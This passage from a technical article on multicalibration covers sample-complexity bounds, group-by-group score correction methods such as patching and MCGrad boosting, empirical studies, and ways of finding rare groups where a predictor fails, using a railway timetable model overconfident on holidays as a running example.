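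A coarse score might pool ten neighbouring steps and report their average. This would be too high for the lower steps and too low for the upper ones, and the errors would cancel. A group of only the lower steps reveals these errors. Because the staircase never goes down, the errors at each score change sign just once along it, so the groups "every step up to number *i*" would be enough to reveal them all. There are *m* such groups, but the proof uses only about (log *m*)⁴. It cuts each stretch of steps into blocks whose lengths are powers of two and labels every block with a short code of pluses and minuses. Each position in the codes defines two groups, the blocks with a plus there and the blocks with a minus. Combinations of these groups approximate every stretch closely enough that a multicalibration error of ε keeps the scores within about ε log *m* of the true chances, on average.

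Scores that accurate identify the staircase, and therefore all the hidden choices. Any two of the staircases differ by at least *h*/16 per step on average, so only one of them can be less than half that distance from the scores.

The last step uses Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can pick the right one of many possibilities from limited information. Identifying the staircase takes an amount of information proportional to *m*. Each labelled case supplies at most about 1/*m*², because the staircases differ by no more than about 1/*m* anywhere, so identification takes at least about *m*³ cases, or roughly ε⁻³. Coin tossing leads to the same figure, since telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by 1/*m* takes about *m*² tosses, and doing this for about *m* coins takes about *m*³.

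The example is contrived but simple, with a single ordered feature and a probability that rises along it. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) also separates multicalibration from plain calibration when cases arrive one at a time. Forecasts that describe more than a single probability need even more labelled cases. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay, each defined relative to the ones before it. They prove that the number of cases needed for *k* linked quantities grows as about ε<sup>−(*k*+2)</sup>, which is ε⁻⁵ for the hospital.

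### Fixed scores, huge classes and weaker guarantees

The algorithm behind the ε⁻³ rate draws its scores at random, so two passengers who ask the same question can see different confidences. Removing the randomness can make the scores miscalibrated. Consider two equally common questions, one that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. A tool reports 2/3 for the first question with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, and it swaps these two scores for the second. The tool is perfectly calibrated, because two thirds of the answers scored 2/3 are right and one third of the answers scored 1/3 are right. But if an engineer fixes one of the two scores for each question, the ECE is at least 1/6.

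This example comes from Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. If questions hardly ever recur, making the random draws in advance does no harm, and if they recur very often, one can measure the accuracy on each directly. The difficulty lies in between. Noarov and Roth give each input a confidence interval that narrows as the input appears more often in the data, and let the random score vary only near that interval before fixing it. This takes about

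$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled cases, which matches the randomised rate. The best earlier rate for fixed scores was about ε⁻⁶. At ε = 0.01, the numerator is 100 plus about 14 for a million groups, so here too the number of groups matters little.

These algorithms have to go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees over a hundred features. The usual solution is an ERM oracle, a procedure that takes weighted cases and returns the group that best fits the weights, without listing the others. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves that about *d*/ε³ labelled cases are enough with such an oracle. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how rich the class is by the largest number of inputs that its groups can divide up in every possible way. Earlier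 methods that used an oracle needed 1/ε⁷ or more.

A learner that can search the class exhaustively needs about ε⁻³ + *d*/ε² labelled cases. With *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁸ cases, against 10¹⁰ with the oracle. Okoroafor shows that the extra cases are unavoidable once *d* reaches about 1/ε, if the learner can access the class only through a reasonable number of oracle calls. The proof uses classes with hidden parameters, so a method that exploits the structure of a particular class, such as decision trees, might still need fewer. Swap multicalibration, the stricter version in which the group can change from one score level to the next, needs about *d*/ε³ cases even with unlimited computation.

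Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker guarantee. It requires calibration over all cases together and, within each group, only that the average score be correct. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives its exact rate. This is one guarantee for which random scores reduce the number of labelled cases needed. In the table, *L* is the natural logarithm of the number of groups, and the last column omits constants and further logarithms.

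| Guarantee | Labelled cases | ε = 0.01, a million groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | *L*ε⁻² + ε<sup>−5/2</sup> | 240,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | *L*ε⁻² + *L*<sup>1/3</sup>ε<sup>−8/3</sup> | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | *L*ε⁻² + ε⁻³ | 1,100,000 |

For exceptions, the guarantee that needs fewer labelled cases is good enough if all members of the group get the same score, as the holidays do. If the members' scores vary, this guarantee adds little to multiaccuracy, because calibration over all cases barely constrains a group that makes up 1% of them.

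### What the rates mean for a rare group

All of these rates use the mass-weighted error. A within-group error of 0.05 on a group of mass 0.01 corresponds to a tolerance of ε = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the general rate becomes

$$\varepsilon^{-3}=\left(\frac{1}{0.0005}\right)^{3}=8\times 10^{9}$$

labelled cases, before constants. That is about 100,000 times the 73,800 random cases for one named group.

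The larger of the two figures applies to the hardest class that anyone could choose, and the railway is unlikely to face a staircase with hundreds of hidden choices. It also uses the same tolerance for every group. On ordinary days, a tolerance of 0.0005 means the confidence must be accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, although nobody requires that much accuracy.

Converting by mass also overstates how many cases the small group itself needs, even when the class is simple. For a within-group error of α in a group of mass γ, the mass-weighted error must be αγ. In a sample of *n* random cases, the noise in the mass-weighted error is at most about √(γ/*n*), which is small when γ is small. This bound equals αγ when *n* = 1/(α²γ), which is 40,000 before constants for α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01. Putting ε = αγ into the rate ε⁻² gives 4 million.

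If the railway cares only about holidays and ordinary days, it can report the measured accuracy on each. 738 labelled holidays are enough to measure the holiday accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

The first bound on the cost of multicalibration did include group mass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

labelled cases are enough, up to a constant, for a within-group error of about α on all groups of mass at least γ. A cruder argument had given α⁶γ⁶ in the denominator. Their algorithm adjusts the scores again and again, and each adjustment changes which cases share a score level. The tests therefore depend on the data, and the simple calculation for a list fixed in advance no longer applies. Drawing a fresh sample after every adjustment would be safe but expensive. They reused one sample with techniques from differential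 privacy, which limits how much a computation can depend on any single case.

For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the 2018 bound is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ before constants and the logarithm, not far from the 8 × 10⁹ above. But as groups get rarer, it grows only as γ<sup>−3/2</sup>, while substituting ε = αγ into the newer rate gives γ⁻³. The older bound is smaller below a mass of about 0.7%, so the substitution overstates how many labelled cases very small groups need, even in the worst case.

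In other results, the number of cases depends on mass in different ways. The guarantee of Haghtalab and colleagues, whose tolerance scales with the square root of the mass, takes about α⁻³γ<sup>−3/2</sup> cases, or 8 million, but it bounds the errors at each score level separately, not their sum. Uniform-convergence bounds, published since 2020, give the number of cases needed to bring the measured error of every predictor in a fixed collection close to its true error. If each score level of interest holds at least a tenth of the group, this takes about 10/(α²γ) cases, or 400,000, before constants and logarithms. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out, such a bound doesn't imply that any predictor in the collection is well calibrated.

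Placing the staircase inside a slice of mass γ gives a lower limit. Cases outside the slice give no information about it, so about α⁻³ labelled cases must fall inside, which requires about α⁻³/γ random cases, or 800,000. The true number needed in the worst case is unknown, but lies between that and the billions given by the upper bounds. None of these theorems gives a sharp bound in terms of both within-group error and group mass.

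### Labelling rare cases on purpose

The theorems on multicalibration assume that labelled cases arrive at random. In practice, labelling usually takes the most work, and one can tell whether a case belongs to a group before its outcome is known. The railway can search 73,800 logged questions for holiday dates and label only the 738 it finds. For a group that makes up 0.01% of questions, it would have to search about 7.4 million questions but would still label only 738.

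If the logs are too short, staff can write extra holiday questions. These should resemble what passengers ask, since a model that is accurate on neatly worded questions may be less accurate on real ones. Adding them also makes holidays a larger share of the sample than of the logs, which distorts the overall accuracy. If half of the labelled questions concern holidays, the timetable model is right on 58.5% of the sample, although it is right on 96.23% of all passengers' questions. Weighting each group by its share of the logs corrects the overall figure, and the accuracy on holidays alone needs no correction.

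Targeted labelling helps with improving the answers as well as the confidence. Multi-group learning looks for one model that does nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group in some collection. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) shows that the excess error on a group can shrink as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{H}||\mathcal{G}|)}{n_g}},$$

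where |ℋ| is the number of models to choose from and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of labelled members of the group. Only the group's own labels count, apart from the logarithm, so a rare group with many labels does as well as a common one. If some model in the collection is perfect on each group, the error falls faster, roughly as 1/*n<sub>g</sub>*, according to *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026).

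The number of labelled cases needed also depends on the algorithm. One simple method has a bound that also depends on the smallest group mass and shrinks only with the cube root of *n<sub>g</sub>*. For an error of 0.05 and a smallest mass of 1%, it requires about 2,000 times as many labelled members as the better rate. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) achieves the better rate with an ordinary decision tree, as long as any two groups are either nested or separate, such as Christmas within public holidays. For large and overlapping classes, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves a rate of about (*d*<sub>𝒢</sub> + *d*<sub>ℋ</sub>)/ε², where *d*<sub>𝒢</sub> and *d*<sub>ℋ</sub> are the VC dimensions of the groups and the models, and ε is again mass-weighted. Using an oracle here requires no extra data, unlike in multicalibration.

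Multi-distribution learning looks for one model that does well on all of *k* sources, which could be *k* groups, and assumes that the learner can request labelled cases from any of them. Drawing the same number from every source takes about *kd*/ε² cases in total, where *d* is the VC dimension of the models and ε is the excess error allowed on each source. A learner that keeps checking where the current model does worst, and requests more cases from there, needs only about (*d* + *k*)/ε². *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) both established this rate. With 100 groups, *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the total falls from 400 million to about 4 million, ignoring constants. Because ε here is the error within each source, we don't need to divide by group mass.

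These results concern wrong answers and don't bound calibration error. This gap matters little for a short list of named groups, because Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to labels from each group. For a large class of overlapping groups, nobody can run a separate search for each one, so random cases become more useful because each can count towards many groups at once.

The adaptive methods also need many rounds of sampling and retraining. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) notes that, when no model is perfect on every source, the earlier algorithms with the best rate take a number of rounds that grows as a power of 1/ε. This is feasible if labels come from an automatic check, but much less so if each round requires waiting for human experts to answer another batch of questions.

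## Correcting scores group by group

An engineer can correct a model's confidence without changing its answers if they have labelled cases from the right groups. The standard method finds a group whose scores are too high or too low, shifts those scores, and repeats until no large error is left. An error's size is usually measured by its effect on the average over all cases, so the method can leave a rare group's scores unchanged.

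### Patching one cell at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this procedure together with multicalibration, and Detommaso and colleagues give a simple version of it. Call the members of one group that share a score level a cell. For a tolerance α, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Round every score to the nearest of the levels 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m*, …, 1, where *m* is 1/α rounded up.
2. In each cell, compute the bias Δ, which is the fraction of right answers minus the score, and then *w*Δ², where *w* is the cell's share of all cases.
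3. For each group, add up *w*Δ² over its cells. If no group's total exceeds α, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest *w*Δ², add Δ to the scores of its members, round again and go back to step 2.

Without rounding, every patch would add more score levels, leaving too few cases in each cell to measure its bias. The loop is necessary because groups overlap. Lowering the scores for holidays also lowers the scores for evening trains that run on holidays, so the evening group may then need its own patch.

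The timetable model has two groups, holidays and ordinary days, and gives every case a score of 0.9623, so there are only two cells. Leaving rounding aside and letting the algorithm run until no bias remains, it makes two patches:

| | Holiday score | Ordinary score | *w*Δ², holidays | *w*Δ², ordinary days | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9623 | 0.9623 | 0.00581 | 0.00006 | 0.0363 |
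| After patch 1 | 0.20 | 0.9623 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.0305 |
| After patch 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.0304 |

Each patch lowers the average squared error by exactly the *w*Δ² of its cell. Since Δ is the average of *Y* − *f* in the cell,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f-\Delta)^2 \mid \text{cell}\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)^2 \mid \text{cell}\bigr]-\Delta^2.$$

This is also why the algorithm must stop. If it has not stopped at step 3, some group's cells add up to more than α. There are about 1/α levels, so at least one of those cells contributes α²/2 or more. Rounding after the patch raises the squared error by at most α²/4, so each patch still lowers it by at least α²/4 overall. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes fewer than 4/α² patches. The first rounding can raise the squared error by up to α, but the rest of the correction only lowers it.

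### When the algorithm stops too soon

With α = 0.01, the algorithm rounds 0.9623 to 0.96, and the holidays have a bias of −0.76. Their *w*Δ² is 0.01 × 0.76² = 0.0058, which is below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops without making any patches and returns a confidence of 0.96 on every holiday.

A tolerance of 0.005 is low enough for the algorithm to set the holidays to 0.20 in a single patch and stop, leaving the ordinary days at 0.96. In general, if a group has mass γ and its members all have the same score, with a bias of Δ, the algorithm patches the group only when the tolerance α is below γΔ². Correcting a bias of 5 percentage points on 1% of cases therefore requires a tolerance below 0.000025. At that tolerance, the grid has 40,000 levels and the limit is 6.4 billion patches. The algorithm would normally need far fewer patches, but if the scores vary, such a fine grid leaves hardly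 any labelled cases in each cell.

The original algorithm avoids this problem by comparing Δ itself with the tolerance and skipping only cells that hold a tiny share of their group. With α = 0.05, it would patch the holidays immediately. But a patch to a small cell barely lowers the squared error, so the worst-case number of patches is larger. The corrected predictor also has to store its patches. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound its size at about *s*/(α⁴γ), where *s* is the size of the test for one group. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is 16 million times *s*, ignoring constant factors, although they describe it as only slightly larger than the tests.

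For a short list of named groups, one regression can replace the whole loop. It adds a constant λ<sub>*g*</sub> to the score for each group *g* that a case belongs to,

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)+\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\lambda_g\,g(x),$$

and chooses the constants that minimise the squared error. At the minimum, a slight change to any λ<sub>*g*</sub> makes no difference to the error, which is only possible if the average of *Y* − *f̂* in that group is zero. The result is therefore multiaccurate on the data used for the fit, however small the groups are. For the timetable model, the regression gives −0.7623 for holidays and +0.0077 for ordinary days. Multiaccuracy is enough here because all holidays get the same score.

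Both methods estimate biases from labelled cases, and the estimates are noisy when a group has few cases at a score level. With 100 labelled holidays at one score level, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 4 percentage points. If the same 100 are spread over ten levels, it is about 13 points at each level. A patch can then replace one wrong score with another. Detommaso and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling all group members whose score is at or below a given level, instead of only those exactly at it. This doesn't change what exact multicalibration requires, as long as accuracy varies continuously with the score.

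### Searching a large class of groups

Step 2 checks every group. When there are too many groups to check individually, the algorithm needs something like the ERM oracle described earlier to find a badly scored one.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a known problem. A weak agnostic learner receives labelled data and a class of yes-or-no tests. If some test in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than chance, the learner must return a rule that also beats chance, though perhaps by less. It is called "agnostic" because this guarantee doesn't require any test to fit the labels well.

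Such a learner makes multicalibration possible. At each score level, the algorithm runs the learner with the errors *Y* − *f* as the labels. The learner either returns a set of cases whose scores need correcting or finds none. If it finds none, no group in the class has a large mass-weighted error at that level.

Conversely, anyone who can multicalibrate for a class can also solve the learning problem for it. Suppose half of the labels are 1, and some group in the class has more 1s than 0s, with 𝔼[*g*(*X*)(*Y* − ½)] = ρ. A multicalibrated score has the same average as the labels on that group, so it must differ from ½ by at least ρ on average over all cases. Because the score is also calibrated overall, guessing 1 whenever it is above ½ and 0 otherwise is right with probability at least ½ + ρ.

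For many natural classes, nobody knows an efficient method that always solves this problem. Practical systems usually grow decision trees, which choose one split at a time and can miss combinations. In the earlier example of coast trains and evening trains, splitting by line alone leaves an accuracy of 50% on both sides, and so does splitting by time of day. Neither split looks worthwhile, so the tree may never reach the combination that reveals the error. A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that every group in the class is well calibrated.

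### Boosted trees that take the score as an input

Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as date, station and time of day. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

In each round, MCGrad fits up to 94 trees, with at most five leaves each, to the features and the current score. The trees adjust the log odds of the score, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)). MCGrad then multiplies the adjusted log odds by a constant close to 1, which makes up for the small weight that boosting gives each tree. The new scores become an input to the next round.

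Because the score is an input to the trees, a leaf can represent a group combined with a range of scores, such as "holiday, and score above 0.9". Once the trees fit well, the errors of the new scores average out to about zero in every such leaf. But the leaves are defined by the old scores, and the new scores may be wrong in different ranges, so the method needs more rounds. When the scores stop changing, the old and new score ranges contain the same cases. On four of the 11 public datasets in the paper, MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds. Stopping after one round more than doubled the group error on six of the 11.

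More rounds also make it easier to fit noise. MCGrad checks the log loss on held-out cases after each round and stops when it rises. Log loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the score gave to what actually happened. If the first round raises the loss, MCGrad keeps the original scores. This protects the average over all cases, but the scores for a small group can still get worse while the average improves.

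Another safeguard guards against false corrections in small groups with extreme scores. Suppose 160 cases have a score of 0.999, and that score is accurate. There is an 85% chance that all 160 answers are right, and a leaf containing only these cases would then push their score towards 1. The default minimum of 160 cases per leaf is therefore not enough. MCGrad also requires the sum of *f*(1 − *f*) over the cases in a leaf to be at least 20. This sum is the leaf's total Hessian, the second derivative of the log loss. At a score of 0.999, it takes about 20,000 cases to reach 20.

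The same rule makes it hard to correct a rare group on which the model is overconfident. At a score of 0.9623, each case adds 0.036 to the sum, so a leaf needs at least 552 cases. A sample of 10,000 has only 100 holidays, so they can't have their own leaf, although five labelled holidays are enough to detect the error. Collecting 552 holidays would take a random sample of about 55,000 cases. If the model reported 0.999, the sample would need about two million. The simple regression is the better tool for a group that someone can already name.

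### What the 2026 theory adds

MCGrad was in use before anyone had proved that its scores settle. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that over *T* rounds, the smallest change in scores between consecutive rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*. The multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at the same rate, provided the trees in each round fit almost as well as possible.

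The guarantee for new cases is much weaker. With *n* labelled cases and *p* possible trees, the error is at most about (*p*/*n*)<sup>1/6</sup> if the number of rounds grows as (*n*/*p*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many cases. The bound also assumes that a tree's output changes smoothly with the score, but an ordinary tree's output jumps at each split. In experiments on five datasets, the error on held-out cases fell at first and then often rose again. It was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. This supports choosing the number of rounds on held-out data, as MCGrad does.

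*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a more general method of the same kind. In each round, a learner chooses a function that computes a new score from the input and the old score. The rounds continue as long as each one lowers the overall squared error by at least α, so there are at most 1/α updates. The scores are rounded to *K* levels only at the end. Rounding is necessary because a predictor that gives almost every case its own score can have a very large calibration error, even if tiny changes to the scores would remove it.

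What this guarantees depends on which updates the learner can make. If it can only add a constant to a whole group, the result is multiaccurate. For multicalibration, it also has to be able to change a group's scores within a chosen interval. The best bound requires updates that raise the scores in some intervals and lower them in others at the same time. Applied to a group of mass γ, that bound gives

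$$\text{within-group error}\le\sqrt{\alpha/\gamma}+1/K.$$

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the first term is 1, so the bound is uninformative for the holidays. Patching has the same difficulty, because correcting the holiday scores lowers the overall squared error by only 0.0058. Setting *K* = 40 and α = 0.00000625 gives a bound of 0.05, but the method may then need up to 160,000 updates. The method also does not necessarily need fewer labelled cases than older boosting methods. It avoids dividing the data into cells in every round, but it needs a more flexible learner, which requires more data.

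### Does correction improve on ordinary training?

Labelled cases used to correct scores could instead have been used to train the model. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses with a fixed amount of data. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. The algorithms were the original patching method and a later family by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao. They mainly measured the worst group's calibration error on test data, using a smoothed ECE that needs no bins.

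On the tabular data, correction rarely helped models that were already well calibrated overall, such as small neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Their worst group's error usually fell by no more than 0.01, though on mortgage applications it fell by 0.03 to 0.05. The neural network also lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy there, because it had less data to train on. For poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, the worst group's error usually fell by 0.05 or more. Many settings of the algorithms didn't help, so finding a good one took a long search.

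Larger text and image models gained more. The original patching method reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that detects tumours in tissue samples, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for a language model that flags toxic comments.

However, isotonic regression brought the language model's error down to 0.032. This older method corrects each score using only the score itself, along a curve that never decreases. Hansen and colleagues found that it often did nearly as well as multicalibration on tabular data too. Isotonic regression gives cases with the same score the same correction, so it can't fix the timetable model, which scores holidays and ordinary days alike. Where it does as well as a group-by-group correction, most of the removable error was therefore probably common to all cases with a given score.

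The results from Meta look very different. Tax and colleagues ran randomised A/B tests of MCGrad on 27 models in live use, all of which already had Platt scaling, another correction that uses only the score. The version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On a second platform, MCGrad improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models and the ECE of 86%. The median reduction in log loss was 1.4%. In a later period, it improved the log loss of 80.3% of 65 models. Some models got worse, and the researchers traced most of the cases they examined to mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

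Tax and colleagues write that this contradicts the earlier findings about isotonic regression and the trade-off with accuracy. Their own benchmark suggests the amount of data explains part of the difference. It used the same named groups as the earlier study and started from a logistic regression model. The table shows the worst group's smoothed calibration error before and after MCGrad.

| Prediction task | Cases | Before | After |
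|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| Mortgage applications | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.035 |
| Employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.014 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.011 |

There was little or no gain on the two smallest datasets, much as Hansen and colleagues had found. The big improvements came on datasets with more than a million cases, whereas the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study had about 200,000.

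The size of the improvement also depends on the starting model. MCGrad is a flexible model with access to all the features, so it can improve a linear model's predictions in general as well as its calibration on groups. On the employment data, it reduced the log loss from 0.226 to 0.151. A well-trained neural network or random forest would probably have captured some of that improvement without any correction. This can't explain the gains on the 27 live models, which were already boosted trees. But those gains were in overall performance, which can improve without any change in the worst group.

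### Whether rare groups gained

Every group in the study by Hansen and colleagues made up at least 0.5% of its dataset. The smallest, married people over 60 in the credit data, had 225 members. A fifth of the data went into the test set, so about 45 of them were in it. About 27% of the group defaulted, so the standard error of the default rate measured in the test set is 6.6 percentage points. Models that were already well calibrated gained at most about 1 point on that dataset, so for them the experiment couldn't show whether this group benefited.

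The tissue images give better evidence. The smallest group there, the images from one slide, made up 0.84% of the data but contained 3,810 images. After correction, the worst group's error was about 0.02, so this slide's error was no higher than that. The study doesn't report the slide's error before correction.

The share of exceptions within a group matters as well as the group's size. The study also used the celebrity photographs on which an earlier network had done badly with blond men. One of its groups was men, who appear in 42% of the photographs. Only 2% of those men are blond, so even a very large error on them would hardly affect the calibration of the group as a whole.

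The MCGrad results on named groups cover the same range of group sizes. Tax and colleagues also measured the worst ratio of error to sampling noise across a large collection of automatically generated groups, and MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average. The original patching method reduced it by only 1.4%, but it was given only the named groups. This ratio can fall because a large group improved, so the reduction is not direct evidence about rare groups. The results from live use are not broken down by group. So neither study shows how correction affects a group like the holidays, which make up 1% of cases and have a very large error that is not visible in the average.

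### When training alone is enough

Theory offers one reason why ordinary training often does well. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider all groups that a network with *k* nodes can pick out from the input and the score. Suppose a larger network has a mass-weighted error of δ on one of these groups. Adding about *k* nodes would be enough to correct that error and would lower the larger network's squared error by at least δ². The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so for any fixed α > 0, there are only a limited number of network sizes at which a few more nodes can lower the best achievable error by more than α.

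The theorem applies to any network whose squared error is within ε of the best for its size. For all but at most (*k* + 2)/α network sizes, the network's mass-weighted error is at most √(α + ε) on every such group.

This result applies to the best network of a given size, measured on the whole population. It doesn't establish whether the usual training methods find such a network or how many cases they need, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training makes a network fair without further work. The result also doesn't extend to simple models. The logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall.

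A rare group requires a very small α + ε. If the group makes up 1% of cases, a within-group error of 0.05 is a mass-weighted error of 0.0005, so α + ε must be at most 0.00000025. With *k* = 10 and this total split evenly between α and ε, the theorem excludes up to 96 million network sizes, and the squared error must be within 0.000000125 of the best possible.

A model that is more accurate overall can have a larger average bias within groups. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data with five continuous features and two yes-or-no features that marked the groups. Random forests often had a lower squared error than a linear model but a larger average bias within groups. The linear model had the group markers among its inputs, and least squares makes the errors average to zero over each marked group in the training data. The simple regression above is multiaccurate for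 the same reason.

Still, the theorem is too pessimistic about rare groups. Its bound is based on an improvement of only δ², which for the holidays is 0.000058, while correcting their scores would lower the squared error by 0.0058, or 16% of the total. A network that can recognise holidays should make this correction if its loss on new cases is close to the best achievable. But once the large error is gone, a remaining bias of 5 percentage points on holidays adds only 0.000025, less than 0.1% of the squared error, and training can easily leave it in place.

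Even the large error can remain if the network memorises its training examples, as the one trained on celebrity photographs did. Its loss on those examples is then close to zero, so further training on them barely changes the network. Correcting its confidence requires labelled exceptions from outside its training data.

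## Finding the groups where the rule fails

Labelled exceptions help correct a score only if something in the input distinguishes them from ordinary cases. Multicalibration covers only the groups in its class, so whoever chooses the class decides which exceptions it protects. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a richer class gives a stronger guarantee, up to the class of all groups that any efficient computation could identify. But even that class can distinguish cases only by using the available information.

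### What the available information allows

As described earlier, 0.9623 is the right score for every question if passengers give the timetable model only a station and a weekday, and holidays are spread evenly over both. More labelled cases of the same kind will not change that score.

Features often separate the exceptions partially. If a fraction *q* of the questions in a group concern holidays, and nothing else in the group affects accuracy, the calibrated score for the group is

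$$0.20\,q+0.97\,(1-q)=0.97-0.77\,q.$$

Suppose half of all holiday questions are about Mondays, and ordinary questions are spread evenly over the week. Holidays then make up 3.4% of Monday questions, which lowers the calibrated Monday score to 0.944. Someone travelling on a holiday Monday still sees a score 74 percentage points too high. A group's calibrated score drops below 0.5 only if more than 61% of its questions are about holidays.

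*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes the same problem in lending. A lender accepts anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. In one community, the predictor predicts exactly who will repay. In another, half the people will repay and everyone gets a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both communities, but the lender rejects everyone in the second.

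The second community needs a refinement, a new calibrated score that keeps all the information in the old one and adds some. Formally, the new scores must average *v* among the cases with old score *v*. For the timetable model, a score of 0.20 on holidays and 0.97 on ordinary days is a refinement of the constant score 0.9623. Garg and colleagues prove that a refinement never makes selection by score worse, for any fixed share of cases selected. If staff can check 100 of 10,000 answers, they can do no better with the constant score than choose at random, which finds about 4 errors. With the refined score, they can check the 100 holiday answers, of which 80 are wrong.

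This refinement requires new information, such as the travel date. Garg and colleagues note that it can be hard or impossible to tell whether a group's outcomes are inherently unpredictable or the predictor has lost information about them. So the railway can't tell from a score of 0.9623 whether knowing the date would help. It has to obtain the dates for some labelled questions and check whether accuracy differs by date.

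### Combinations of recorded attributes

The most direct source of groups is the data the operator already records. Columns such as date, station and time of day can be combined into groups such as "public holiday and coast line". According to Tax and colleagues, engineers struggle to list such groups by hand because they may not have settled which groups matter, the definitions may change with law or company policy, or they may just want better predictions overall. A model with hundreds of features can also produce tens of thousands of possible groups.

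Their method, MCGrad, searches the combinations automatically, although its trees are so small that a leaf can combine at most four yes-or-no conditions.

The search can fail even when the data contain the right information, if that information is in the wrong form. If the date is stored as a number, a tree has to isolate each holiday separately, using two splits for each. With ten equally busy holidays a year, each accounts for 0.1% of questions. MCGrad's minimum leaf size then requires a sample of about 550,000, ten times as many as for all holidays together. The splits would also be wrong the next year for holidays that move, such as Easter. A column that marks public holidays avoids both problems, because one split on it isolates them all.

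### Clusters inside the model

Free text may have no useful columns to group by. But a neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar lists. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) forms groups by applying *k*-means to these lists, with four clusters by default. The *k*-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the inputs and assigns each input to the nearest.

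The method first fits one correction to all labelled cases, with parameters θ₀, and then a separate correction for each cluster. For cluster *k*, it chooses the parameters θ<sub>*k*</sub> that minimise

$$\sum_i w_k(x_i)\,\ell_i(\theta_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

where ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the log loss on case *i* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is larger for inputs closer to the cluster's centre. The second term penalises departures from the overall correction. Its strength λ doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so a cluster with few cases stays close to θ₀. A new input gets a mixture of the cluster corrections, weighted by its closeness to each centre.

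On six tabular datasets, where the representations came from tree models, ordinary correction lowered the average log loss from 0.376 to 0.300. Clustering lowered it by only about another 0.5%, but it helped in all 36 combinations of dataset and model size.

Four clusters are too few to isolate a rare exception. If every holiday question fell into one cluster containing a quarter of all cases, holidays would make up 4% of that cluster, and the calibrated score would be 0.939. Using more clusters leaves fewer labelled cases in each. The smallest medical dataset in the study had 5,110 patients. A fifth of them were set aside for correction, so a cluster with 1% of that fifth would contain about ten patients.

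Clustering has a more basic problem when the model relies on a shortcut. If the model ignores dates, its representations of holiday and ordinary questions may be almost identical, in which case adding more clusters will not separate them. Lavi and colleagues say their method targets differences that the model has already encoded, and they do not claim a multicalibration guarantee.

### Proxies for an attribute nobody recorded

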